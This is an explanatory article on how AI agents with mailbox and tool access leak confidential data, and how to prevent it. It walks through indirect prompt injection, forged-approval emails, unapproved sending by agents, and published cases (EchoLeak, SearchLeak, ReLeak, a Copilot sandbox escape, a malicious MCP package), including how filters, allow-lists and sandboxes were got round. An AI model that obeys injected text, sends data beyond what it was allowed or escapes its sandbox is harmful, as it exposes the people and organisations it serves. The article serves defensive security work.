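# Data exfiltration by AI agents through email and other outbound channels, and how to prevent it

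## How an agent with a mailbox comes to leak data

Data exfiltration is the movement of confidential data to someone not entitled to it. In computer security, the term usually describes an intruder copying files off a network. An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can use tools to search a mailbox, open a document or send a message on a person's behalf. It can move confidential material out of an organisation without any break-in, because sending things is part of its job. An outsider who gets the agent to read suitably worded text may be able to choose what it sends and to whom.

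### What happens when an agent acts

A language model only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives the details, such as the words to search for or the address to write to, and ordinary software carries out the request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process. The application sends the model a question and a list of available tools, the model replies with a tool call, and the application runs the code. The application then returns the result to the model together with everything that came before, and the model writes an answer.

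A model's context is the text it reads at each turn. For example, a hypothetical agent, the finance assistant, can read a finance director's mailbox and files and send mail in the director's name. When the director asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the context contains the developer's standing instructions, the director's request and the tool descriptions. After the agent searches the mailbox, the context also contains the full text of every message it found. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

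Data leaves the organisation only when software outside the model executes a call, so there is always a place for a check that does not depend on the model's behaviour. The attacker does not have to write the call, because ordinary sentences in incoming text can lead the model to write it. These sentences are the danger, since developers can easily filter out ready-made tool calls, as Simon Willison (2023) observed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, an early design for a safer assistant.

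### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance what is a command and what is only a value, so that the database never executes the value. Willison and others coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the analogy is falsely reassuring. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and has no separate category for text it must not obey. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train the model to give it less weight. David C regards both as attempts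 to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

Developers tag each piece of text a model receives with its source, such as the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found some evidence that models go wrong by inferring the source from the text's style, even when the tag identifies a different one. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which source the model attributes a passage to. When they tagged text written in a user's style as tool output, the probes still put the probability that it was user text at 76–88% across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

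They then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to give up a file while it summarised a web page, varying only the framing around the hidden command. The agent complied 2% of the time when the probes scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when they scored it as most like user text. Since the command itself did not change, the difference is hard to explain by the model recognising a bad request in some cases and missing it in others. It is not yet known whether much larger models share the flaw to the same degree.

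Some research tries to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture in which the model represents, from its first layer onward, which tokens it may follow as instructions and which it may not. This improves scores on tests of separation but doesn't guarantee separation the way a parameterised query does. For now, anyone securing an agent has to assume that any text in its context may work as an instruction.

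### What the attacker can do, cannot do and wants

Early discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider could plant instructions in material that an application would later retrieve. They named this technique indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. They also foresaw the mailbox case, in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it off by email.

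The attacker in this setting is weak by the usual standards of computer security. They can write to the director, publish a web page, or edit a file that the agent will later open, but they cannot log in, read the mailbox or call any of the tools. They want confidential data to arrive somewhere they can read it. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, calls this *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. It defines the technique as sending sensitive information in the inputs of a legitimate-looking tool call to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls.

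The agent therefore supplies the access that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority induces it to misuse its own authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the finance assistant, that means reading every file the director can read and writing to anyone in the director's name.

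### Three conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 16 June 2025) describes three conditions that together allow an agent to leak data. The agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content the attacker cannot reach the model, and without a way out the data stays inside. A mailbox meets the first two conditions, since it is full of private correspondence and anyone can write to it, and permission to send mail meets the third.

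The idea is about two years older than its name. In *Prompt injection*, published on 14 April 2023, Willison (2023) discussed a prototype assistant that could search and answer its owner's email, and pointed out that nothing prevented it from obeying an incoming message that told it to forward other mail. Eleven days later, the post on the Dual LLM pattern proposed rules to prevent this. A model that reads untrusted content should not be able to take actions that an attacker could abuse. Where private data might mix with that content, the model should use only services that can be trusted not to leak, and should produce no outbound links or images. The 2025 post made the idea easier to remember and listed many products in which researchers had found the flaw, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose case *EchoLeak* (2025) documents.

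Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the three conditions into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of them within one session, and an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's third condition is broader than Willison's because it covers any change the agent can make to a system, so an agent that can delete records but not send anything still meets it.

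Willison has long argued that the outbound channel is usually the easiest condition to remove, because an agent without private data or outside text is of little use. OpenAI took that approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests but does not block injected text from reaching the model. Anthropic has relied more on the model and the checks around it. In August 2026 it published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in its coding agent's automatic mode. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation, and doubted that the mode could catch a malicious software package presented as a routine step in a job. The attempts came from 72 scenarios, all for coding agents. The results show that successful injections can become rare,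 but not how well an agent with access to a finance director's mailbox would resist a persistent attacker.

### One leak, step by step

Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary "Email-Bot" and three ways to protect it: letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or letting it send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. For the finance assistant, suppose an attacker has taken over the email account of one of the company's suppliers.

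1. **The email arrives.** It asks about an overdue invoice and also contains text meant for the assistant. A detector, which is a separate classifier or model that looks for injected instructions, could catch it here. A rule that admits only known senders would let it through, because the company knows this supplier.

2. **The director asks for a summary of the morning's mail.** The software fetches the messages and places the supplier's text in the context beside the director's request. From here on the software could cut the agent's powers. David C recommends a principle that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier may not open the director's files, so neither could the agent.

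3. **The model asks for the quarterly forecast.** It emits a tool call that searches the director's files. Its training or its prompt may prevent this, but such a content instruction, a defence that relies on the model to behave, only lowers the odds. Software could refuse the call outright, since summarising mail requires no access to files.

4. **The forecast enters the context.** Confidential figures and an outsider's text now sit in one sequence. Information-flow control, a set of rules that follow data from its source and decide from its labels where it may go, would mark the session as confidential and block any later call that leads outside.

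5. **The model asks to send a message.** The call contains an address and a body with the figures in it. An allow-list, which names the only permitted destinations, would stop a message to an unfamiliar address. It would not stop a reply to the supplier's own account, which the attacker also reads. Content inspection, the scanning of outgoing messages for confidential material, might recognise the figures. The software could also hold the draft until the director approves it.

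6. **The message leaves.** Prevention is over, and what remains is to notice the leak and limit the damage. The director, meanwhile, may have an accurate summary of the morning's mail and no reason to look further.

A commercial product has failed in a similar way. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes how, when a user asked the Superhuman email assistant to summarize recent mail, one untrusted message could make it leak the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. The data left through a web form rather than an email. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the flaw.

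### Leaks without a hidden instruction

The agent in that sequence was injected, meaning it followed instructions that an outsider had placed in the text it read. The same forecast can leak without any such instructions. Suppose the supplier falsely writes that the director agreed last week to share the forecast, and asks for a copy. An agent that complies is misled, because it has acted on the kind of false claim that also fools human assistants.

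Detectors are little help against emails that falsely claim the user's approval. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, with one version of each pair asserting an authorisation the user had never given. Two widely used detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. In a further test, a second model repeatedly rewrote such emails to get an assistant to send a message, although the user had asked it only to read. The assistant sent one in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails, most often because the rewritten email contained a forged earlier message from the user. The test counted any message sent, confidential or not, so the figure measures how easily a false approval gets the assistant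 to send a message, not how much data would leak.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also explain why better training may not remove the problem. If the agent cannot check a claim of approval, it cannot tell a true claim from a forged one. Any policy must then treat both alike, so it will either refuse some honest requests or grant some dishonest ones. The remedy is to check outside the email, for example by asking the director.

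Agents with real mailboxes have made the same error. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and few restrictions. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, said the matter was urgent and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. These are single cases from an exploratory study that also recorded refusals, so they don't show how often agents leak data. The apparent sender of a request matters a good deal. In the tests that *ClawSafety* (2026) reports, agents rejected every request from an unknown address,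 while requests for data succeeded most often when they came from a team lead or direct manager.

In the last case, the agent leaks data without an attacker. The director asks the assistant to answer the supplier's question about payment dates, and it attaches a workbook that also contains the forecast. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a mistake of this sort in 100 scenarios. A colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external communication needed sign-off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never sent it, and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12%.

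A plain instruction works well against mistakes because nobody is trying to talk the agent out of it. A detector does not stop mistakes, and Meta warns that the Rule of Two is not sufficient protection against them. The allow-list also fails when the agent sends the wrong file to a permitted supplier. A software-enforced rule that the forecast may not leave the company would have stopped the assistant whether it was following an injected instruction, had been misled or had made a mistake, because the rule applies regardless of why the model tried to send it.

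## Why email is worth more to an attacker than other channels

An office agent usually has several outbound channels, or routes by which its actions can carry data out of the organisation, such as email, web requests, chat posts and shared files. Email combines more of what an attacker wants than any of the others, although many published attacks have used other channels. Companies have email so that strangers can write to them and get an answer, which makes it hard to block an agent's access to email without making the agent less useful.

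### What a mailbox offers an attacker

A stranger can email the finance assistant and receive its reply at the address they wrote from, so an attacker needs no other system to deliver instructions or collect data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools incident data from almost a hundred contributors, found that email was still the main vector in breaches that rely on deceiving a person. In simulated phishing campaigns, the median click rate was 1.4%. Even a rate that low can be worthwhile for an attacker when sending another email costs almost nothing, and an attacker can send an agent as many differently worded messages as it will read.

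Outgoing mail is just as open. A mail server will try to deliver to any address without prior arrangement, and anyone can create an address in minutes. The director has to write to new customers, lawyers and applicants, so nobody can list all the legitimate recipients in advance.

An email can also carry whole files, such as a forecast workbook with its formulas, while data smuggled out in a web address has to fit into a few thousand characters. Many mail tools let the agent attach a file by naming it. The file's contents then never appear in the text the model writes, so a check of only that text will miss them.

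Mail from the assistant looks genuine because it is. Receiving servers use three standards to check whether a message really comes from the domain it names, which is the part of the address after the @ sign:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiver checks it against a key that the owner has published.
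- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the owner publishes what receivers should do with a message unless SPF or DKIM passes for the domain that the reader sees.

The finance assistant sends through the company's own mail system, so a message containing the stolen forecast passes all three checks. This matters little for simple theft, because the attacker will accept the mail whether or not it passes. It matters more if the attacker wants the agent to write to someone else, such as a customer who trusts the director. Incoming mail is also affected, because a message from a supplier's hijacked account passes the same checks. Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, and noted that the service's reputation and authentication can make such mail look more like ordinary marketing.

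Many online services send password-reset links and login codes by email, and treat whoever can read them as the account's owner. If the agent forwards one of these messages before it expires, the attacker may get into an account that the agent cannot open. Other messages in the mailbox help an attacker plan a fraud. In Technology Decisions' *AI-enabled email accounts can be an insider threat*, Daniel Avulov of the security company Barracuda points out that an attacker can deduce a company's structure from its messages. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes an exercise in which the company's testers played intruders who had taken over an employee's account, including its AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot. They used Copilot to make sense of a crowded inbox and then to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style.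 The testers typed their requests directly, so the exercise shows how useful a mailbox is once someone controls the assistant, but not how easily an outsider could gain that control by email.

A leak by email is also easy to overlook because finance staff send attachments to outside addresses every day. Verizon makes a similar point about dishonest employees, who are hard to catch in real time because they use access they need for their work.

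An attacker can use email features to hide a leak or keep it going. A blind copy goes to an address that the other recipients cannot see. A forwarding rule makes the mail server pass on every message that matches it, even after the agent's session has ended. If an agent has permission to create such rules, one successful injection can expose months of future mail. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026) reports that Barracuda's testers began by having the assistant create an inbox rule that hid warnings from the account's owner. Few agents need permission to create rules, so withholding it rarely limits their work.

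Once a message has reached an outside server, the sender can rarely get it back. Outlook's recall function generally works only within the sender's own organisation, and Gmail's undo button works only during the few seconds before the message is sent. LegalVision's *What Are Your Reporting Obligations if You Send an Email* advises British businesses to try a recall or ask the recipient to delete the message unread. If the recipient confirms they have done so, the business may not have to notify the regulator. This only helps if the recipient is honest, which an attacker who arranged to receive the message is not.

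### Two cases in which mail was the way out

*A Copilot Studio Story 2*, by Sharbat (2025) of the security company Zenity, describes an attack that used email both to reach an agent and to steal data. The target was a replica of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building platform. The agent read incoming requests, looked up missing details in company records, and forwarded each request to the right employee. Any email to its inbox triggered it, and no control outside the model stopped it from emailing strangers.

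Sharbat's emails first got the agent to name its data sources. The agent answered a further email with a complete file showing which employee looked after which account, and another with dozens of customer records from Salesforce, a customer database. Nobody had to click on anything or approve the replies. Message size limited each theft to about 100 rows of a file, by Sharbat's estimate, but every new email started the agent again, so a thief could have taken more by sending more emails.

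Sharbat reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. The original emails then stopped working, but Sharbat concluded from further tests that Microsoft had mainly added a detector, which left the underlying design unchanged. Sharbat expects differently worded emails to get past the detector.

Sharbat also advises developers to specify exactly which addresses may trigger an agent. This suits an internal assistant, but a customer service agent has to read mail from strangers. It would have been easier to restrict where this agent could send mail, because its job was to forward requests to the company's own staff. Sharbat attacked a slimmed-down copy, so the case is evidence that the design was weak, not that anyone stole data from McKinsey.

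In the second case, the tool itself leaked the email, without any injection. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, someone unconnected with it published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package let agents send mail through Postmark using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. From version 1.0.16, one added line of code blind-copied every message to an outside address.

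Koi, the security company that discovered the package, warned that it exposed password resets, invoices and internal memos. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same version as the one in which the leak began.

An agent using this package could leak data without making a mistake. The model wrote a correct tool call to the correct recipient, and the tool then added another recipient. Neither better training nor a detector would have helped, and an allow-list that checked only the model's call would have approved the call. Software could catch the extra address only by examining the message after the tool had finished with it. MITRE's definition of exfiltration through agent tools also covers malicious tools like this one.

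Nobody has established how much mail the package stole. Koi put it at 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, but it started from 1,500 weekly downloads and guessed how many were in active use and how much mail each organisation sent. Paubox, an email company, reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Koi and Postmark both describe fifteen harmless versions that built up trust, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, users had only two days to come to trust the package, and Koi's estimate is probably too high. Deleting the package from npm did not protect people who had already installed it, because their copies kept working.

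### Hidden instructions in real phishing mail

Criminals have begun to put text meant for AI assistants in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The visible text offered a password-protected attachment, which led to malware or the theft of login details. Hidden text could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. The sample email came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

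On 22 October, the email security company Sublime Security observed another campaign, aimed at financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to have the support of the target company's executives. An invisible instruction told any agent reading the message to forward it, with its PDF, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attackers wanted a payment rather than data. An allow-list of the company's own addresses would probably have let the forwarded message through, since it was going to a colleague.

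Sublime tested the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Neither October report describes an agent obeying the instructions at a real company, or any data stolen as a result.

Most prompt injection in circulation is meant to fool AI security tools rather than to make an agent leak data. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reports that attempts to make these tools judge a message harmless accounted for almost all the injection Sublime Security had been seeing in real attacks. In one example from Sublime, the attacker tried to sway the filter's verdict by hiding the text of an ordinary newsletter, with no instructions for an agent, inside a phishing email.

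Microsoft researchers looked for hidden AI instructions in email by searching for Unicode tag characters, which most programs do not display but a language model can read. Matches rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages they sampled contained no instructions for an AI. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise those words.

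Microsoft's search covered only one way of hiding text, and its daily figures end in June, before the October campaigns. Leaks may also go unnoticed, so the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Still, Microsoft, Barracuda and Sublime all sell email security, so they have good reason to publicise any theft they find. For now, their reports support treating injection by email as a real and growing practice, but not as a common cause of data loss.

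### How often people send mail to the wrong place

People often leak data by email by mistake, with no attacker involved. Data emailed to the wrong recipient is the most common type of personal data breach that organisations report to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Beyond Encryption, an email security vendor, counts 1,744 such incidents in the ICO's figures for 2023, or 16% of the total. The law firm Chubb Bulleid puts the share at 18% of 2,970 incidents in the first quarter of 2024. By October to December 2024 it had reached 21%, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025).

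These figures do not prove that staff became more careless. The ICO assigns each incident to the type that fits best, has changed how it records data over time, and advises caution about trends. The pattern also appears in Guernsey, where the ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* again lists emails to incorrect recipients as the most common type of reported breach.

Verizon finds a smaller share, in a different kind of sample. It attributes about 8% of confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 (1,750 of more than 22,000) to errors. Misdelivery is one of the three most common errors, but it includes paper documents as well as email. Verizon's contributors include forensic investigators, insurers and police forces, who see more break-ins than wrongly addressed messages. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), errors made up 25% of breaches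 in the 2024 edition and 12% in the 2025 edition. A rise in other kinds of breach could lower the share even if people made as many mistakes as before.

Employees also send data out on purpose without meaning harm. Verizon found that convenience was the motive in 60% of breaches where insiders misused their access, and its typical example is someone who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. An agent could easily do the same on request. If a director asks it to send the forecast to a private address, the request is genuine and the address is correct, but the transfer may still break company policy.

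None of these sources reports how many emails people sent correctly, so they provide no human error rate to compare with an agent's. They do show that a company has reason to control outgoing mail even if it never expects an attack. A control at the mail server, which handles messages from both people and agents, would also catch some staff mistakes.

An agent's errors can do more damage than a person's. An employee who picks the wrong name from a list usually sends one message to a stranger who did not ask for it. An agent following injected instructions sends the data to someone who wants it, and will do so again whenever the attacker writes to it.

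### Email compared with other channels

The table compares email with three other channels under common office settings. Administrators can change many of these.

| Channel | Reach | Capacity | Visibility | Ease of restriction | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Any address in the world | Whole files, up to a size limit | Mail logs show it among much similar traffic; other recipients cannot see a blind copy | Software can easily enforce a list of recipients, but new contacts make the list hard to keep complete | Almost none outside the company |
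| Web requests | Any server that the network allows | A few thousand characters in a web address; whole files in an upload | The user often sees nothing; network logs may show the request | Easy if the agent needs a few known sites, hard if it browses freely | None |
| Chat posts | Colleagues, and any outsiders whom the settings admit | Messages and files | Everyone in a shared channel can see the post; fewer people see a private message | Fairly easy, because an administrator can block outside contacts | Partial: an administrator can delete the post but not copies of it |
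| Shared file links | Anyone with the link, if the company allows public links | Whole folders, including later changes | Sharing logs show it, if someone checks them | Fairly easy, because an administrator can turn off outside sharing | Partial: the owner can withdraw the link but not downloaded copies |

Other channels have some advantages over email. A shared folder can carry more data, and a web request is often harder for the user to notice. Messaging apps often accept contact from outsiders by default, according to Verizon, which describes attackers who posed as the help desk to contact employees through Microsoft Teams. A company can usually block outside contact in chat with little disruption, but an assistant that handles a director's email is of limited use if it cannot write to people outside the company.

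Published attacks complicate the case for putting email first, because some used other channels to take data out. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, put the data in the address of an image. Superhuman's email assistant leaked data through a web form. MITRE also lists documents, customer records, and generated images and videos as possible carriers of stolen data.

This partly reflects what the agents could do. An assistant that only answers questions has no send tool to misuse, so a researcher attacking it has to get data out another way. Many products that do have a send tool ask the user to approve each message, while an image may load without approval. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how attackers would treat an agent that can send mail freely. The Copilot Studio case is a better guide because that agent could email anyone without approval, and Sharbat needed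 only email to get the data out.

How much protection email needs therefore depends on the agent's permissions. If the finance assistant can send mail on its own, that permission should have the strictest limits, because an attacker can use it without finding a flaw in the surrounding software. If the assistant can only draft messages for the director to send, email is much less risky and the other channels should be secured first, since the assistant may still leak the forecast by loading an image from an attacker's server.

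## Finding every way data can leave

An AI agent that cannot send email can still leak confidential data in other ways, so anyone securing an agent has to list its outbound channels before deciding which ones to restrict. Some of these channels are not tools, so a list of the agent's tools will not include them. For example, when a chat window displays an image, it requests the image from a server, and that request can contain confidential text. Some of the best-documented leaks have used this channel.

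### How to make the list

The work takes three passes:

1. List the agent's tools and note what each one transmits. Include tools meant for reading, because opening a web page means sending the page's address to a server, and the address can contain text that the agent has just read. Also include tools that only seem to write inside the company. A file saved in a folder has left the company if a supplier can open that folder.
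2. Follow the agent's output to everything that displays or processes it, such as the chat window, the program that previews a draft email, and the background software that scans new files. Any of these may contact an outside server when it finds an address in the output.
3. List the services that the agent and these programs may contact, and find out whether each one will contact somebody else on request. Link previewers, image searches and translation sites all fetch addresses that a user supplies.

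The record for each channel should name who can ultimately receive the data, since the first recipient may pass it on. A search query normally reaches only the search company, where an attacker cannot read it, while the address of a web page the agent requests reaches whoever runs the site.

The next step is to record how much data can leave in one action and whether the agent can repeat that action. Even a channel that carries little data at a time is often enough to leak sensitive information. For example, a forecast with 40 lines and 12 monthly columns contains 480 figures. At eight characters each, they total 3,840 characters, which fit in two web addresses of 2,000 characters each.

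The last thing to record is whether and when a person sees the transfer. A director who approves a draft can stop it, but one who can only check the Sent folder may find out a week later. If the data leaves when the director's browser loads an invisible image, the director will probably never know.

The case study *EchoLeak* similarly advises developers to map unintended ways data can leave and to extend security reviews to "render surfaces", the places where software displays a model's output. A company that buys an agent can review the agent's tools by itself, but it needs the vendor's help with the rest, because only the vendor knows which background programs will handle the output. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, shows how much a buyer could miss without that help.

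### Leaks through the display of an answer

In January 2025, Aim Labs, a research team at Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Copilot. Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, but its answers could contain images. It writes answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which an image is included by giving its address. The browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears. If the address contains confidential data, the server at that address receives the data with the request.

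Aim called the attack EchoLeak. It began with an email from outside the company, which Copilot retrieved when the user later asked an ordinary question. The user did not have to click on anything, so security researchers call this a zero-click attack. Three controls should have stopped it, and all of them failed:

- **The injection classifier.** Microsoft's detector scanned incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI. Aim's email read like a request to its human recipient, so the detector let it through. More training might catch that particular email, but people ask colleagues to collect documents every day, and such a request becomes an attack only when an assistant acts on it.
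- **Link removal.** Copilot's software deleted links to outside sites from its answers. Markdown has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter covered only one of them. A filter that looks for forbidden forms will miss any form its developers forgot. A display that accepts only a few harmless kinds of formatting does not have this weakness.
- **The browser's allow-list.** A website can give the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which its pages may load images and other material. Copilot's policy ruled out the attacker's server but permitted a Microsoft Teams service that generates previews of web pages. That service would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

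The browser's allow-list worked as written, since the browser contacted only a permitted domain. The researchers had also explored SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, as a possible go-between before they settled on Teams. The email also kept Copilot from mentioning it in the answer, so the user would have noticed at most a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to act. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described the method as an extended variant of attacks, already seen in a dozen products, that hide private data in the address of a link.

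*EchoLeak* rates eight defences against the attack and expects four of them to prevent the zero-click leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, an image server that accepts only addresses the application has signed, and human approval. These ratings are judgements, because the study drew on public material and did not reproduce the attack. The first rating also depends on which addresses are permitted. The study advises developers to permit only the application's own domains, but Microsoft owns Teams, so it could have followed that advice and still had the same vulnerability.

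A year later, an attack called SearchLeak got data out of Copilot in much the same way. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that the security company Varonis found it in Copilot's search tool for businesses. The instructions arrived in a link rather than an email, and the victim had to click it once. The search tool accepted a query as part of its web address, and Copilot treated the query's text as instructions. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so a filter that checks links by their domain would be unlikely to block it.

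By then, Microsoft had a control that turned any formatting code in an answer into harmless plain text. But the control ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image. Taler recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display.

The content security policy again blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed every address at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from an address that the user supplies. In Taler's demonstration, Bing passed on the subject line of an email to the attacker. A subject line holds very little data, but in a login email it often contains the login code.

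Microsoft published its advisory on this flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. Varonis first published Taler's account, *SearchLeak* (2026), on 15 June. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft called the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the victim had to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and found no evidence of malicious use.

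The inventory needs a separate entry for each format that a chat window can display, because a filter for links and images may not cover diagrams. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes an attack by the researcher Adam Logue that used Copilot's support for Mermaid, a notation for diagrams. The attack began when a user asked for a summary of a spreadsheet that contained hidden instructions, and it also required a click.

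### Leaks through files and code

On 3 December 2026, Aim Security's research team, now Cato AI Labs at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each begins with an email that the victim doesn't have to open. Copilot retrieves the email while answering an ordinary work question and follows the instructions in it. Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacks differ in how the data gets out.

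One attack used an image in Copilot's answer to send data out through Bing. Varonis had described a similar route in June, but this one still worked when Cato reported it later in the summer. Unlike SearchLeak, this attack did not require a click.

Another used files that Copilot creates. Copilot can write a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document and save it in the company's online storage. In Cato's tests, the assistant followed injected instructions and put a link containing confidential data into such a document. Microsoft's background software then processed the new file and followed the link. Antipov (2026) writes in a Russian news report, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, that the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

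This attack would defeat several reasonable precautions. A filter on Copilot's chat answers does not check file contents. A content security policy governs the user's browser, which was not involved here. A control that monitors the agent only during a session would miss the leak, because the data leaves after the session ends. The pass over displays and processors therefore has to include software that handles a file later, such as programs that index or preview it.

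The last attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the assistant write and run short programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated from the rest of the system. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that Microsoft's documentation described outgoing network traffic as blocked. Cato's researchers got around the block and sent data directly to an outside server, without relaying it through Bing or any other service. Agents built with Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

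*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published on 6 August by the security company Rubrik, describes another escape from Copilot's sandbox. The attack started when a user asked about a malicious document. It gave the attacker a live connection to the user's Copilot session, so the attacker could send a request, read the answer and decide what to ask next. An inventory should note whether a channel works in both directions, because an attacker who can see the first results can then search for the most valuable data.

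The table gives the dates for the three sets of attacks.

| Attack | How the data left | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image address, passed on by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Image address, passed on by Bing | Date not given | By June 2026 | June 2026 |
| ReLeak: image | Image address, passed on by Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
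| ReLeak: document | Link in a generated file | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak: code | Direct connection from the sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers knew of anyone exploiting these flaws against a customer. Microsoft fixed all of them on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and about three months or more to close the later route through Bing. During that time a customer could not have known about the specific flaw, but one who had listed images as a possible channel could still have taken precautions, such as preventing Copilot from reading outside email.

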